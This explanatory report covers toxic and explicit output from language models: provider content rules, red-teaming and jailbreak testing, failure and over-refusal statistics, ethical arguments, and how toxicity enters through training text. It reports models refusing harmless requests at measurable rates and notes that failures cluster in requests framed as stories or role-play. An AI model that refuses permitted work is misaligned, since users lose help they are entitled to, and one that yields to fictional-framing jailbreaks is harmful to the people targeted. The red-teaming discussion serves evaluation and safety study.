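# Toxic and explicit output from language models: why it is a harm, how red-teaming finds it and how often it occurs

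## What counts as toxic or explicit output

Toxic and explicit output is text from a language model that insults, demeans or threatens people, or that describes sex or violence graphically. A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The companies that offer these models write rules about what the models may produce, train them to follow the rules and test them before release. Outside researchers also test them. Microsoft took down Tay, an earlier chatbot, after hostile users got it to post racist and sexual tweets. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites this episode as a reason to look for failures before the public finds them.

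A chatbot builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Based on the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Many systems limit the draw to more likely tokens. The chatbot that Perez and colleagues tested drew only from the most likely tokens that together made up 80% of the probability. This excludes very unlikely tokens but still leaves much to chance. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, one unlucky draw near the start can change the rest of the reply, and the same prompt may produce a harmless answer nine times and an insult the tenth.

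*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) scored model output with Perspective API, an automated detector whose makers define toxicity roughly as rudeness or disrespect that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. The researchers gave several models the opening halves of sentences from web pages and drew 25 continuations of each. One of the models was GPT-3, at that time a base model, which is trained only to predict the next piece of text and has no later safety training to make it decline harmful requests. Even for openings that were not toxic, GPT-3 had a 50% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation among the 25.

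### Toxic, explicit, disallowed

Writers define toxicity differently. In this report, toxic output is text from a model that insults, demeans, threatens or harasses a person or group, and explicit output is sexual or graphically violent text. Both terms apply whether or not the provider's rules allow the text. Disallowed output is output that breaks the provider's own content rules, so what counts as disallowed depends on the provider and the date.

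A provider may well want its model to write a demeaning insult that a novelist requests for a villain, even though a detector that sees only the words will probably flag it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, bars gratuitous abuse of individuals but allows it when the user explicitly asks for it and no other rule forbids it. In one of its examples, a computer science professor who describes themselves as short and balding asks for a roast. OpenAI marks the roast as the correct reply and a refusal as a violation. Such a refusal is an over-refusal, which means the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

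A love scene between consenting adults, written for an adult who asked for it, is explicit but not toxic, because it demeans nobody. Some providers still forbid such scenes.

Text can be toxic without containing a single rude word, as when a paragraph of measured prose argues that one ethnic group is naturally less intelligent than another. Automated detectors are prone to miss such text because, as Gehman and colleagues note, they give too much weight to swearwords and slurs. The detectors also overrate the toxicity of innocent sentences in which someone mentions being gay. Tone is also a poor guide to what the rules allow. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a cheerful advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn that rules out white people. The model should write the advertisement but leave out the exclusion because it is based on race. If an equally polite request rules out parents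 instead, the model should write exactly what the user asked for.

Translation is the clearest case of output that can be toxic without being disallowed. OpenAI lets its models translate, summarize or correct text that the user supplies, even text the models would not be allowed to write themselves. It reasons that the user already has the text, so little further harm can follow. A faithful translation of a hateful leaflet is therefore toxic but permitted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, the safety report released with that model in April 2026, gives the model a score of 0.868 for avoiding disallowed hate on a set of hard conversations, down from 0.943 for the previous model. When OpenAI looked into the low score, it found that the test had counted permitted translations of hateful text as disallowed output.

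### The categories, and who draws the lines

Providers sort disallowed output into categories. Those relevant here are hate (attacks on people for traits such as race, religion, sexual orientation or disability), harassment (abuse of a particular person), sexual content, sexual content involving minors, and gore. Providers' safety reports usually also cover self-harm, extremism and help with crimes, which are mostly different problems.

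Categories change even within one company. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published less than two weeks after the April report, merges hate and harassment into one test because the two overlapped, so readers can no longer track a separate harassment score from report to report. It also renames "violence" as "gore" to distinguish bloody descriptions from requests for help in hurting someone.

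The differences between companies are larger, especially over sexual content. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules forbids erotica and extreme gore except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other appropriate contexts. A user who asks for a steamy story about two people on a train should get the story without the graphic part. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, is stricter. It prohibits depictions of sex acts, content about fetishes or fantasies, and erotic chats, with no exception for art. Its prohibitions apply to the people who use the model, while OpenAI's rules apply to the model's behavior.

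xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sits at the permissive end. A policy tracker, in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, reproduces an xAI clause of October 2026 warning that the service may contain coarse language, sexual situations or violence, depending partly on the modes a user selects. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, those modes have included ones named "Spicy" and "Unhinged". There are limits here too: SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, posted on xAI's website, bans undressing real people in images and depicting anyone's likeness pornographically.

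Sexual content involving minors leaves much less room for argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid it, including in fiction.

The limits also change over time and vary with the user's age. OpenAI relaxed its rules on sexual and violent text in February 2025 and announced that October that it would also allow erotica for adults. Fortune (2025) describes the two steps as one continuous change of course. In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that after repeated delays the erotica project had no launch date and the existing limits still applied. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record another revision of the rules in August 2026, partly about how models should relate to teenagers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tighter limits on sexual content and graphic violence for users whom the company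 knows or predicts to be under 18. The same love scene can therefore be disallowed at Anthropic, acceptable at OpenAI in a literary setting, and disallowed at OpenAI if the user appears to be under 18.

### Testing a model

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find and fix its failures. The model being tested is called the target model. Some red-teamers ask it ordinary questions, while others use jailbreaks, which are prompts or whole conversations designed to get past a model's safety training. A judge then decides which replies count as failures. The judge can be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories), or another language model.

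Perez and colleagues describe the procedure in a form that covers most later work. A red-teamer, in their case a language model, writes a test prompt x, and the target model produces a reply y. A judge, r(x, y), then predicts whether y is harmful given x. The judge needs the prompt as well as the reply because "Yes, all of them" is harmless as an answer to a question about library books but vicious as an answer to whether immigrants are criminals. Perez and colleagues found that detectors that ignored the earlier dialogue, including Perspective API, had poor accuracy, so they trained their own classifier. OpenAI uses language models as judges for its tests of disallowed content.

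Testers report results in two main ways. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as producing harmful output, so lower is better. A safe completion rate, which some of OpenAI's reports call not_unsafe, is the share of replies that the judge finds not disallowed, so higher is better. A safe completion rate of 0.82 means that 18% of replies failed. The rate doesn't measure how bad those replies were, and a reply that is toxic but permitted should count as safe.

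Test results also depend on whether the test includes the product's filters. OpenAI runs these tests on the model alone, without the filters that surround it in the finished product, so a model can fail a test with text that no user would have seen. For GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, OpenAI added a filter to stop graphic erotica from reaching users.

### What a rate needs in order to mean something

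The statement that a model "produces toxic output 4% of the time" means little unless readers also know which prompts the testers used, how many times they tried each one, who or what judged the replies, and what the 4% is a percentage of.

Prompts usually have the biggest effect on the measured rate of offensive output. Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a base model from the AI company DeepMind with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They asked it half a million machine-written conversational questions, and their classifier marked 3.7% of the replies as offensive. When they trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, the rate rose above 40% with the same chatbot and classifier. Neither figure is the chatbot's true rate, because each applies only to the questions that produced it.

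Current safety reports deliberately test models on two kinds of prompts. A challenge set contains prompts chosen because models tend to fail on them, while a representative sample contains prompts drawn to resemble ordinary use. In OpenAI's April 2026 report, GPT-5.5 gave disallowed replies in 17.8% of the harassment cases in the challenge set. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labeled the replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially break the harassment rules. The challenge-set rate is more than 300 times higher, but only the ordinary-use rate estimates prevalence, the share of all outputs in ordinary use that are toxic or disallowed.

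Using a different judge or different rules can change the measured rate of toxic or explicit output even when the model is the same, as the translation requests showed. OpenAI warns that its policies, judges and test sets change over time, and that scores from earlier reports are generally not directly comparable with the latest ones.

The failure rate depends on which replies are judged and whether failures are counted per reply or per conversation. Suppose a model replies ten times in a conversation and only the fourth reply is abusive. The failure rate is 10% if counted per reply, 100% if counted per conversation, and zero if only the last reply is judged. OpenAI scores the final reply in its standard tests, but scores every message the model sends in its simulated long conversations about mental health.

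The rate per user differs again, because it depends on how the abusive replies are spread across users. Suppose a thousand people each have ten conversations of ten replies, and 0.056% of the replies are abusive. That makes 56 abusive replies out of 100,000. If each goes to a different person, 5.6% of users have received one. If all 56 go to five people who were looking for abuse, the share is 0.5%. The second pattern is plausible, because Perez and colleagues found that offensive replies lead to more offensive replies later in the same conversation, so the failures cluster.

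That leaves the number of tries, where a little arithmetic goes a long way. Say that a model fails on some prompt with probability p each time it answers. It gets through one try safely with probability 1 - p, and through k independent tries with probability (1 - p)^k. The chance of at least one failure in k tries is what remains:

1 - (1 - p)^k

If a model fails on 1% of tries, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent tries is 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th try.

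The formula applies to one prompt with one fixed p, so using it with an average over many prompts can mislead. An average failure rate of 1% may mean that every prompt fails one time in a hundred, or that one prompt in a hundred fails every time and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a prompt and has to find one that fails. Working backward from GPT-3's 50% chance of a toxic continuation in 25 tries gives about 2.7% per try if all the openings were equally risky. The openings surely differed in risk, and several toxic continuations of one opening count only once in that 50%, so the average rate per try must have been higher than 2.7%.

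The attempts must also be independent, but a determined person rewords the request after each refusal and is more likely to succeed on the tenth try than on the first. A p measured on first tries therefore understates the danger. OpenAI's test of resistance to jailbreaks uses attackers that adapt to the model's answers during the conversation and have a budget of n attempts. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. Even if the attackers learned nothing between attempts, a model that failed 1% of the time would pass with a budget of 100 only about 37% of the time.

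## The ethical case against toxic and explicit output, and the objections

A failure rate is the share of replies that break a provider's rules, so it matters only as much as the rules do. Campaigners against pornography want those rules tighter, while some novelists, scholars and defenders of free speech want them looser. Much of the disagreement is about whether a text can wrong the user who reads it, a group it describes, or a real person who never saw the conversation.

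### Abusing the user

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished harm from offence in *Harm to Others* (1984) and *Offense to Others* (1985). You harm people when you wrongfully set back their interests, the things they have a stake in, such as health, reputation or income. Offence is wrongfully causing an unpleasant state, such as disgust, shame or anger, that passes and leaves those interests intact. Feinberg thought offence could also justify restrictions, but milder ones.

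The argument that toxic output harms the user rests on three premises: abuse from a chatbot can set back the user's interests, the user did not agree to it, and the provider could reasonably have prevented it. The first premise is the doubtful one. A programmer whose coding assistant calls him an idiot is probably only briefly annoyed, but a 14-year-old who confides in a companion chatbot every night may be seriously harmed if she reads for weeks that nobody could love her.

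A skeptic can answer that insults hurt because someone holds us in contempt, and a language model has no contempt to express. This is a good reply in the programmer's case but a weaker one in the teenager's, because she is harmed by coming to believe the sentence, and she can believe it without thinking that anyone meant it.

Abuse that a user didn't ask for is wrong even if it only offends. Feinberg weighed how intense and lasting an offence was, and how easily people could have avoided it, against the value of the conduct to the person responsible and to everyone else. A student who asks a model for help with fractions and gets a sneering reply could not have foreseen it. The sneer has almost no value to weigh against the offence, since no person wanted to express it and nobody learns anything from it. Providers therefore don't need proof of psychological damage to justify suppressing such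 output.

Consent affects whether output wrongs someone. Feinberg accepted the old legal maxim that you do not wrong people by doing what they willingly accept, and OpenAI's rules similarly allow for consent in some cases. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides them into hard rules, which no user or developer can override, and defaults, which they can. OpenAI explains that the policy against abuse is a default, so a request for a roast generally outranks it.

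But a man who asked for jokes about his bald patch did not agree to a threat twenty messages later, and a child cannot validly consent to everything an adult can. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began moving every user it detects as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. This protects only the teenagers OpenAI detects, and any adult it mistakes for a teenager loses a choice adults are supposed to have.

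### Erotica for adults

An adult who asks a model for a sex scene or an insulting roast clearly consents to it, and nobody else has to see the result. In *Do We Have a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Ronald Dworkin argued that people have a right to moral independence, meaning that a government may not restrict their liberty merely because others find their tastes degrading.

Dworkin's argument limits governments and doesn't entitle anyone to a company's services, so Anthropic may turn down erotica just as a publisher may. But the argument does imply that distaste alone is a poor reason to refuse a private request. Protecting children is a better reason, but it doesn't fully explain Anthropic's ban on erotic writing, because the company's consumer site, claude.ai, is open only to adults, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic could still reply that some children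 ignore the age limit, or that a model that writes erotica is harder to keep from producing worse material.

OpenAI has wavered publicly on whether to allow explicit output. In 2024 it told its models to avoid erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity, but said it was exploring whether to allow such content, the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown reported. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024), a campaign group, called it shocking that a company publicly committed to preventing child sexual abuse would consider this change. OpenAI nevertheless promised erotica to adults in October 2025. According to TechSpot, it was to come in an "adult mode" for users who had verified their age, due in the first quarter of 2026.

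In March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode again. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*, the company still believed in treating adults like adults but wanted more time to get the experience right. Later that month OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely.

Reports differ on why OpenAI shelved erotic ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from staff, investors and advisors. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes the Financial Times on two worries behind the pushback, that users would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot and that minors would see sexual material. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment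 before deciding. TechSpot gives a business reason, that the company was refocusing on other products.

The worry about attachment is the most interesting of these because consent doesn't settle it. A user can agree to read an erotic story without agreeing to become dependent on the model that writes it. Whether this happens often enough to justify refusing every adult is an empirical question, and by wanting more research, OpenAI in effect admitted that it didn't know the answer. It had still not revived the plan by September 2026, when A Crítica reported on it.

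### Demeaning a group

Most complaints about hateful output concern people who are not in the conversation. Jeremy Waldron makes the best-known argument on their behalf in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). In a decent society, he argues, members of every group can go to work, the shops and school without having to wonder whether others accept them as equals. He calls this assurance, and treats it as something everyone helps maintain through their behavior. Someone who puts up a racist poster damages it by telling the targets that they don't belong and telling other racists that they have company. This injures the targets' dignity, by which Waldron means their basic standing in society. He does not think the law should protect anyone's feelings from offence.

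This argument applies to a chatbot only if its output erodes public assurance. A hateful paragraph on one user's screen barely does so, because nobody else sees it. The argument is much stronger when the output is posted publicly, as with the antisemitic posts that xAI's Grok made on X in July 2025. It also works when a model gives thousands of users the same demeaning answer, since they may then bring the same idea into shared classrooms and offices.

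Rae Langton's *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993) argues that speech can itself subordinate people. It builds on J. L. Austin's observation that people often act by speaking, as when an umpire calls a player out. Langton's example is a legislator in apartheid South Africa who declares that Black people may not vote. His declaration helps to put them in an inferior position, rather than only describing that position or upsetting them. On her account, speech subordinates people when it ranks them as inferior, makes discrimination against them seem legitimate, or takes away their rights and powers.

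Subordinating people in this way requires authority, which a drunk shouting in the street doesn't have. Langton was writing about pornography, and Leslie Green objected in 1998 that pornographers lack this authority. His objection applies less to chatbots, because many users consult them as they would an expert. If that gives chatbots authority, a calm and confident answer that one ethnic group is naturally less intelligent comes closer to subordination than a burst of slurs, which most users would recognize as a malfunction. A provider that only suppresses bad words would then miss the more serious wrong.

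Language model researchers more often speak of representational harm, which Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues described in 2017. A system causes representational harm when it depicts a group as inferior or strange, or leaves it out altogether. It causes allocative harm when it deprives people of a job, a loan or some other good. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues apply the idea of representational harm in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argue that models trained on web text reproduce the outlook of the people who dominate the web, that readers absorb the stereotypes in the output, and that some of this output ends up back on the web, where later models may train on it.

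Laura Weidinger and colleagues, in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), group toxic language with stereotypes and exclusionary norms as related risks. One of their examples is a model that defines a family as a married man and woman with children. This definition excludes single parents and gay couples, even though it contains no insult.

The evidence about effects is weak. It is easy to show that a model produces a stereotype, but much harder to show how much reading it changes what people believe or do. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many were vague about what was harmful, to whom and why. The idea is also an argument against overly broad filtering. A filter that stops a model from discussing gay life because it treats the vocabulary as obscene erases gay people, as the definition of a family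 did.

Defenders of free expression object to this reasoning. John Stuart Mill held that even false opinions are worth hearing, since people whose beliefs are never challenged forget why they hold them. Dworkin argued in 2009 that a democracy that silences bigots weakens its right to enforce anti-discrimination laws against them, because they had no fair chance to argue against those laws. Both arguments are for protecting speakers. A user whose chatbot refuses to write a racist pamphlet can still write one himself, so he loses little as a speaker besides convenience.

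Readers have more to lose when a model refuses. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), defend constitutional protection for AI output partly because users have a right to receive information and to use the software to create their own speech. A student who wants to understand how a racist movement recruits needs to see its arguments stated well, and neither Waldron nor Langton has any reason to withhold them from her.

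Historians, translators and moderators have the clearest claim to an exception. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and a historian who translates a hateful leaflet mentions its slurs without aiming them at anyone. OpenAI lets its models translate such material, which is consistent with this distinction, but models don't always apply it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes asking models to edit posts by real people, some of which contained hate speech. The models refused to edit some of these, and the researchers removed the refusals from their analysis. That was sensible for their purpose, but it left them with a politer set of posts than the public had written, and a historian of racism would need the posts that were removed.

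Fiction and satire are harder to judge. A racist character in a novel has to sound racist, and satirists often attack a view by pretending to hold it. But anyone who wants toxic output can claim to be writing a novel. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed Claude Opus 5's failures in several areas and reported that they were concentrated in requests presented as a mockup, a story or a role-play.

One way to judge fictional requests is to ask what the text could do outside the story. Working instructions for a weapon are dangerous even in fiction, so a fictional frame shouldn't persuade a model to provide them. The sheriff's insult to an invented prisoner does much less harm outside the story. Providers can therefore allow much more toxic fiction about invented people than about real ones, such as a classmate.

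### Real people and children

Suppose a student has a chatbot write a sexual story about a classmate and passes it around the school. Whether or not readers find it offensive, the student has used the classmate's identity for a sexual purpose without her agreement and exposed her to harassment. He has set back her interests in her reputation and in controlling who treats her sexually. Feinberg thought that people could be harmed without knowing it, as when someone slanders them behind their back, so the classmate has a complaint even if she never reads the story.

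It is less clear that the user wrongs his classmate if he shows the story to nobody. People have private fantasies about acquaintances, and few would call a fantasy a violation of rights. A written story differs mainly in that other people could end up reading it. A provider therefore has reason to refuse even when the user promises secrecy, because it can't check the promise and the classmate would be the one harmed if he broke it.

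Political satire has long used sexual mockery, so a flat ban on sexual text about real people would forbid some satire of public figures. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected a crude parody in which the preacher Jerry Falwell describes incest with his mother, because no reasonable reader would take it as fact. An exception for satire would not cover text meant to arouse or to humiliate a private person.

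Text has also drawn less legal attention than pictures. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, but not stories. Perhaps this is reasonable, since readers are less likely to mistake a story for evidence.

Sexual content about a real child violates the child whether or not anyone finds it offensive, and no consent could make it acceptable. When the child is invented, there is no such victim, so the objection from fiction has some force. The US Supreme Court relied partly on this absence of a victim in 2002, when it struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show minors. Those who want an absolute rule answer that abusers can use such material to persuade children that abuse is normal, and that a model that will write it about an invented child can easily write it about a real one. They can add that the rule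 would restrict literature little, because a novelist can depict abuse and its aftermath without sexualizing the victim.

OpenAI treated the ban on sexual content involving minors as absolute even while it loosened other rules. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* explains that the February 2025 rules allowed models to translate or summarize anything a user supplies except such content. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced guidance for developers and a tool to detect child sexual abuse material.

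Survivors, teachers and parents need to discuss abuse, so a ban on sexualizing children must not rule out the whole subject. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 refused only 0.15% of legitimate child-safety requests when run without special instructions. But Anthropic also reports that the model, when asked to research how abusers groom children, assumed good intentions and gave more detail on their tactics than Anthropic thought wise.

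### Whose words are they?

Langton's argument depends on there being a speaker, and it is doubtful that a chatbot is one. On the usual view, insulting people involves intending them to recognize your contempt. Bender and colleagues describe a language model as stringing words together according to patterns in its training text, without intending to communicate. Readers infer an intention anyway, because they are used to fluent sentences coming from people who mean them.

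If that is right, a demeaning sentence from a model isn't an insult in the full sense. The teenager is injured either way. A landlord who ignores a broken stair is to blame when someone is hurt on it, even though nobody intended the injury. So the arguments from harm don't require a speaker, although Langton's argument does.

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), Philip Nickel suggests that law or convention can assign a machine's words to a person or organization that then answers for them, an arrangement he calls proxy speech. A Canadian tribunal did something similar in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

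Blame for toxic output has to be divided among the developer that trains the model, the deployer that builds a product on it and the user who types the request. Suppose a small company uses a large company's model to build a homework helper for children, and the helper responds with abuse to a child who asked about fractions. The child is not to blame. The two companies share the blame, because the developer made a model prone to such output and the deployer put it in front of children.

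A deployer's share of the responsibility depends on what it could have done to prevent the harm. In July 2026 Anthropic ran long simulated conversations about child safety and scored Claude Opus 5 against a rubric. The model behaved appropriately throughout 86% of them on its own, and 99% with the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on claude.ai. Anthropic encourages other companies to add comparable safeguards where children may be present. A deployer that knows this and adds none is partly responsible for the difference.

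A user who spends an evening getting past a model's safety training to produce a racist leaflet is in a different position, because he chose the content and, if he distributes it, is its publisher. Under its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, OpenAI holds people accountable for inappropriate use and may cut off their access, while giving developers moderation tools to protect their own users. But the user's blame doesn't excuse the developer, who was also careless if the trick was well known and easy to block.

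Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, since their makers can't predict what they will do. Developers can't predict the exact sentence a language model will produce, but they can predict the kind of sentence, which is why they test for toxic and explicit output. Bottling companies can't predict which bottle will burst either, and courts have long held them liable when one does.

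A developer that seeks free-speech protection by calling a model's output its own speech becomes the speaker of the model's insults. Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company sued over a teenager's death, relied instead on its users' right to receive speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

### What a refusal costs

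Refusing a harmless request can also wrong people, often the people the rules should protect. A model may refuse to help a rape survivor with a statement to the police, or to tell a gay teenager what a word he heard at school means. Speakers of African American English are at particular risk when a provider relies on automated detectors, because some detectors rate their dialect as more toxic.

How a model refuses also matters. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons for 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason for 92% of its own. Explaining a refusal is usually courteous, but giving ethical reasons for refusing an innocent request also accuses the user of wrongdoing.

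How often models refuse legitimate requests depends on the test. In July 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on its own set of legitimate requests about sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic reported that the model refused 0.09% of them without the claude.ai instructions and 0.47% with them. The tests did not include the extra safeguards that Anthropic runs around the model in production.

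Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models in August 2026 with the companies' filters switched on. Each model answered each prompt once, and a reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one. The table gives the share of harmless prompts each model refused in three public test sets. XSTest contains safe questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject are newer and harder, with prompts chosen or written to provoke needless refusals.

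| Model | XSTest (250 prompts) | OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | FalseReject (1,187) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The models wrote these refusals themselves. Anthropic's filter stopped a further 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts and 13.0% of the FalseReject prompts sent to Opus 5, so a user would have seen a refusal far more often than the table suggests. The judges probably overcount refusals a little. Jordan reports that in a check of 100 replies, the judges and a human reader clearly disagreed on eight, and in seven of those only the judges saw a refusal.

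The prompts also cover many subjects besides toxic and explicit text, and the subject strongly affects how often a model refuses. *RefusalBench* (2026) tried twelve harmless biology prompts five times each, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.7%. Those figures shouldn't be applied to love stories or hate-speech research, but they show that a low average refusal rate guarantees little to a person working in one sensitive field.

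Anthropic's figures also allow a rough estimate of what extra safety costs. The claude.ai instructions raised Opus 5's rate of harmless replies to harmful requests from 96.34% to 98.54%, so they prevented about 22 harmful replies per thousand such requests. They also added 3.8 refusals per thousand legitimate ones. (The two sets of tests used slightly different settings, so the instructions may not account for the whole change.) Suppose users send H harmful requests and B legitimate but sensitive ones. The instructions then prevent 0.022H harmful replies and cause 0.0038B needless refusals, and the two are equal when

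B / H = 0.022 / 0.0038 ≈ 5.8

If there are more than about six legitimate requests for every harmful one, the needless refusals that the instructions cause outnumber the harmful replies they prevent. The instructions may still be justified. Someone who thinks a harmful reply is ten times as bad as a needless refusal should accept them up to about 58 legitimate requests for every harmful one. Almost everyone would consider sexual content involving minors far more than ten times as bad as a needless refusal, while a rude limerick is probably less bad than one. The level of caution should therefore vary by subject.

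### Who makes the rules

The companies have settled these questions differently. OpenAI has moved toward letting adults decide. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) justified the looser rules of February 2025 by appeal to intellectual freedom, while keeping guardrails against real harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized its guidance in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases.

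Anthropic's flat ban on erotic writing means the model doesn't have to judge whether a sex scene has literary merit, but a serious novelist gets the same refusal as everyone else. xAI instead lets users choose coarser modes, an approach that relies mostly on their consent. Users can't consent on behalf of other people, though, and xAI's ban on pornographic depictions of real people is consistent with that limit.

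Critics object that a few companies shouldn't decide what everyone may write with the most useful writing tool available. The usual reply, that a private company may publish what it likes, is weaker when there are only a few companies. A novelist rejected by one publisher can try many others. If the main AI providers all adopted the same ban, the effect would begin to resemble censorship, even without a government order.

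Providers' rules currently differ a good deal, and anyone with a suitable computer can run a freely downloadable model without a provider's supervision. This is a fair answer to the novelist, who can choose another model. But it doesn't help the classmate in the sexual story or the group in the hateful leaflet, because they don't choose the model, and a user who wants to demean them can go to whichever provider allows it.

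## How toxic language enters a model from its training text

A language model learns to write abuse the same way it learns grammar and geography, by predicting text that people wrote. Developers build a base model by feeding it an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and having it guess each token from the tokens before it. The training software then scores the guess with a penalty:

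penalty = −ln p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if p is 50% and 4.6 if p is 1%. The software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across all the training text.

The training formula does not depend on what a token means. If a forum comment ends in a slur that the model gave a 1% chance, training raises that chance, just as it would for the last word of a recipe. A base model that never predicted slurs would predict web text less accurately.

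The model also learns when abuse is likely. If three comments in a thread insult the referee, the fourth probably will too, so a model trained to predict text gives an insult a higher probability there than after three comments about the weather. A user who types abuse into a base model will therefore often get abuse back.

Clues about a text's source also affect what a model writes next. A sentence that begins "The mayor announced on Tuesday that" probably comes from a newspaper, and newspapers seldom insult the officials they report on. CTRL, a model of 1.63 billion parameters released in 2019, makes such clues explicit. Each document in its training text began with a label for the collection it came from, so a user can get text that resembles Wikipedia, or web pages shared on Reddit, by starting the prompt with the matching label.

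### The RealToxicityPrompts study

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues measured how much the opening of a text affects the toxicity of what a model writes next. They drew sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of about eight million English web documents that Reddit users had linked to, and scored them for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API. They took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all, and cut each one in half to use the first half as a prompt. They counted a prompt as toxic if it scored at least 0.5 on its own. About 22,000 prompts were toxic by this measure, and about 77,000 were not.

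The researchers then had GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL write 25 continuations of each opening, each up to 20 tokens long. They ran CTRL twice, once with its web label and once with its Wikipedia label, and counted the two versions as separate models. They tested GPT-3 without OpenAI's content filter, according to the project's web page, the Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts*.

They reported two measures. The first, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest of the 25 scores for each opening, averaged over all the openings. It shows how bad the worst output tends to be. The second, toxicity probability, is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

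| Model | Expected maximum, non-toxic openings | Expected maximum, toxic openings | Toxicity probability, non-toxic openings | Toxicity probability, toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL, web label | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia label | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

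GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the version of GPT-2 in this test, but it did no better. This may be because OpenAI designed GPT-3's training text to resemble GPT-2's. GPT-1 did worst, although it learned from books rather than the web. The researchers scored a sample of 100,000 sentences from those books and found a lot of toxic text there too.

By the repeated-tries formula, GPT-3's 0.50 for non-toxic openings implies an average rate of at least 2.7% per continuation, and its 0.87 for toxic openings implies at least 7.8%. The more the toxic continuations are concentrated on a few openings, the further the true averages exceed these minimums. Suppose 40% of the non-toxic openings never led to anything toxic and the other 60% were equally risky. Each risky opening would then need an 83% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, or 6.9%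 per try, and the average over all the non-toxic openings would be about 4.1%.

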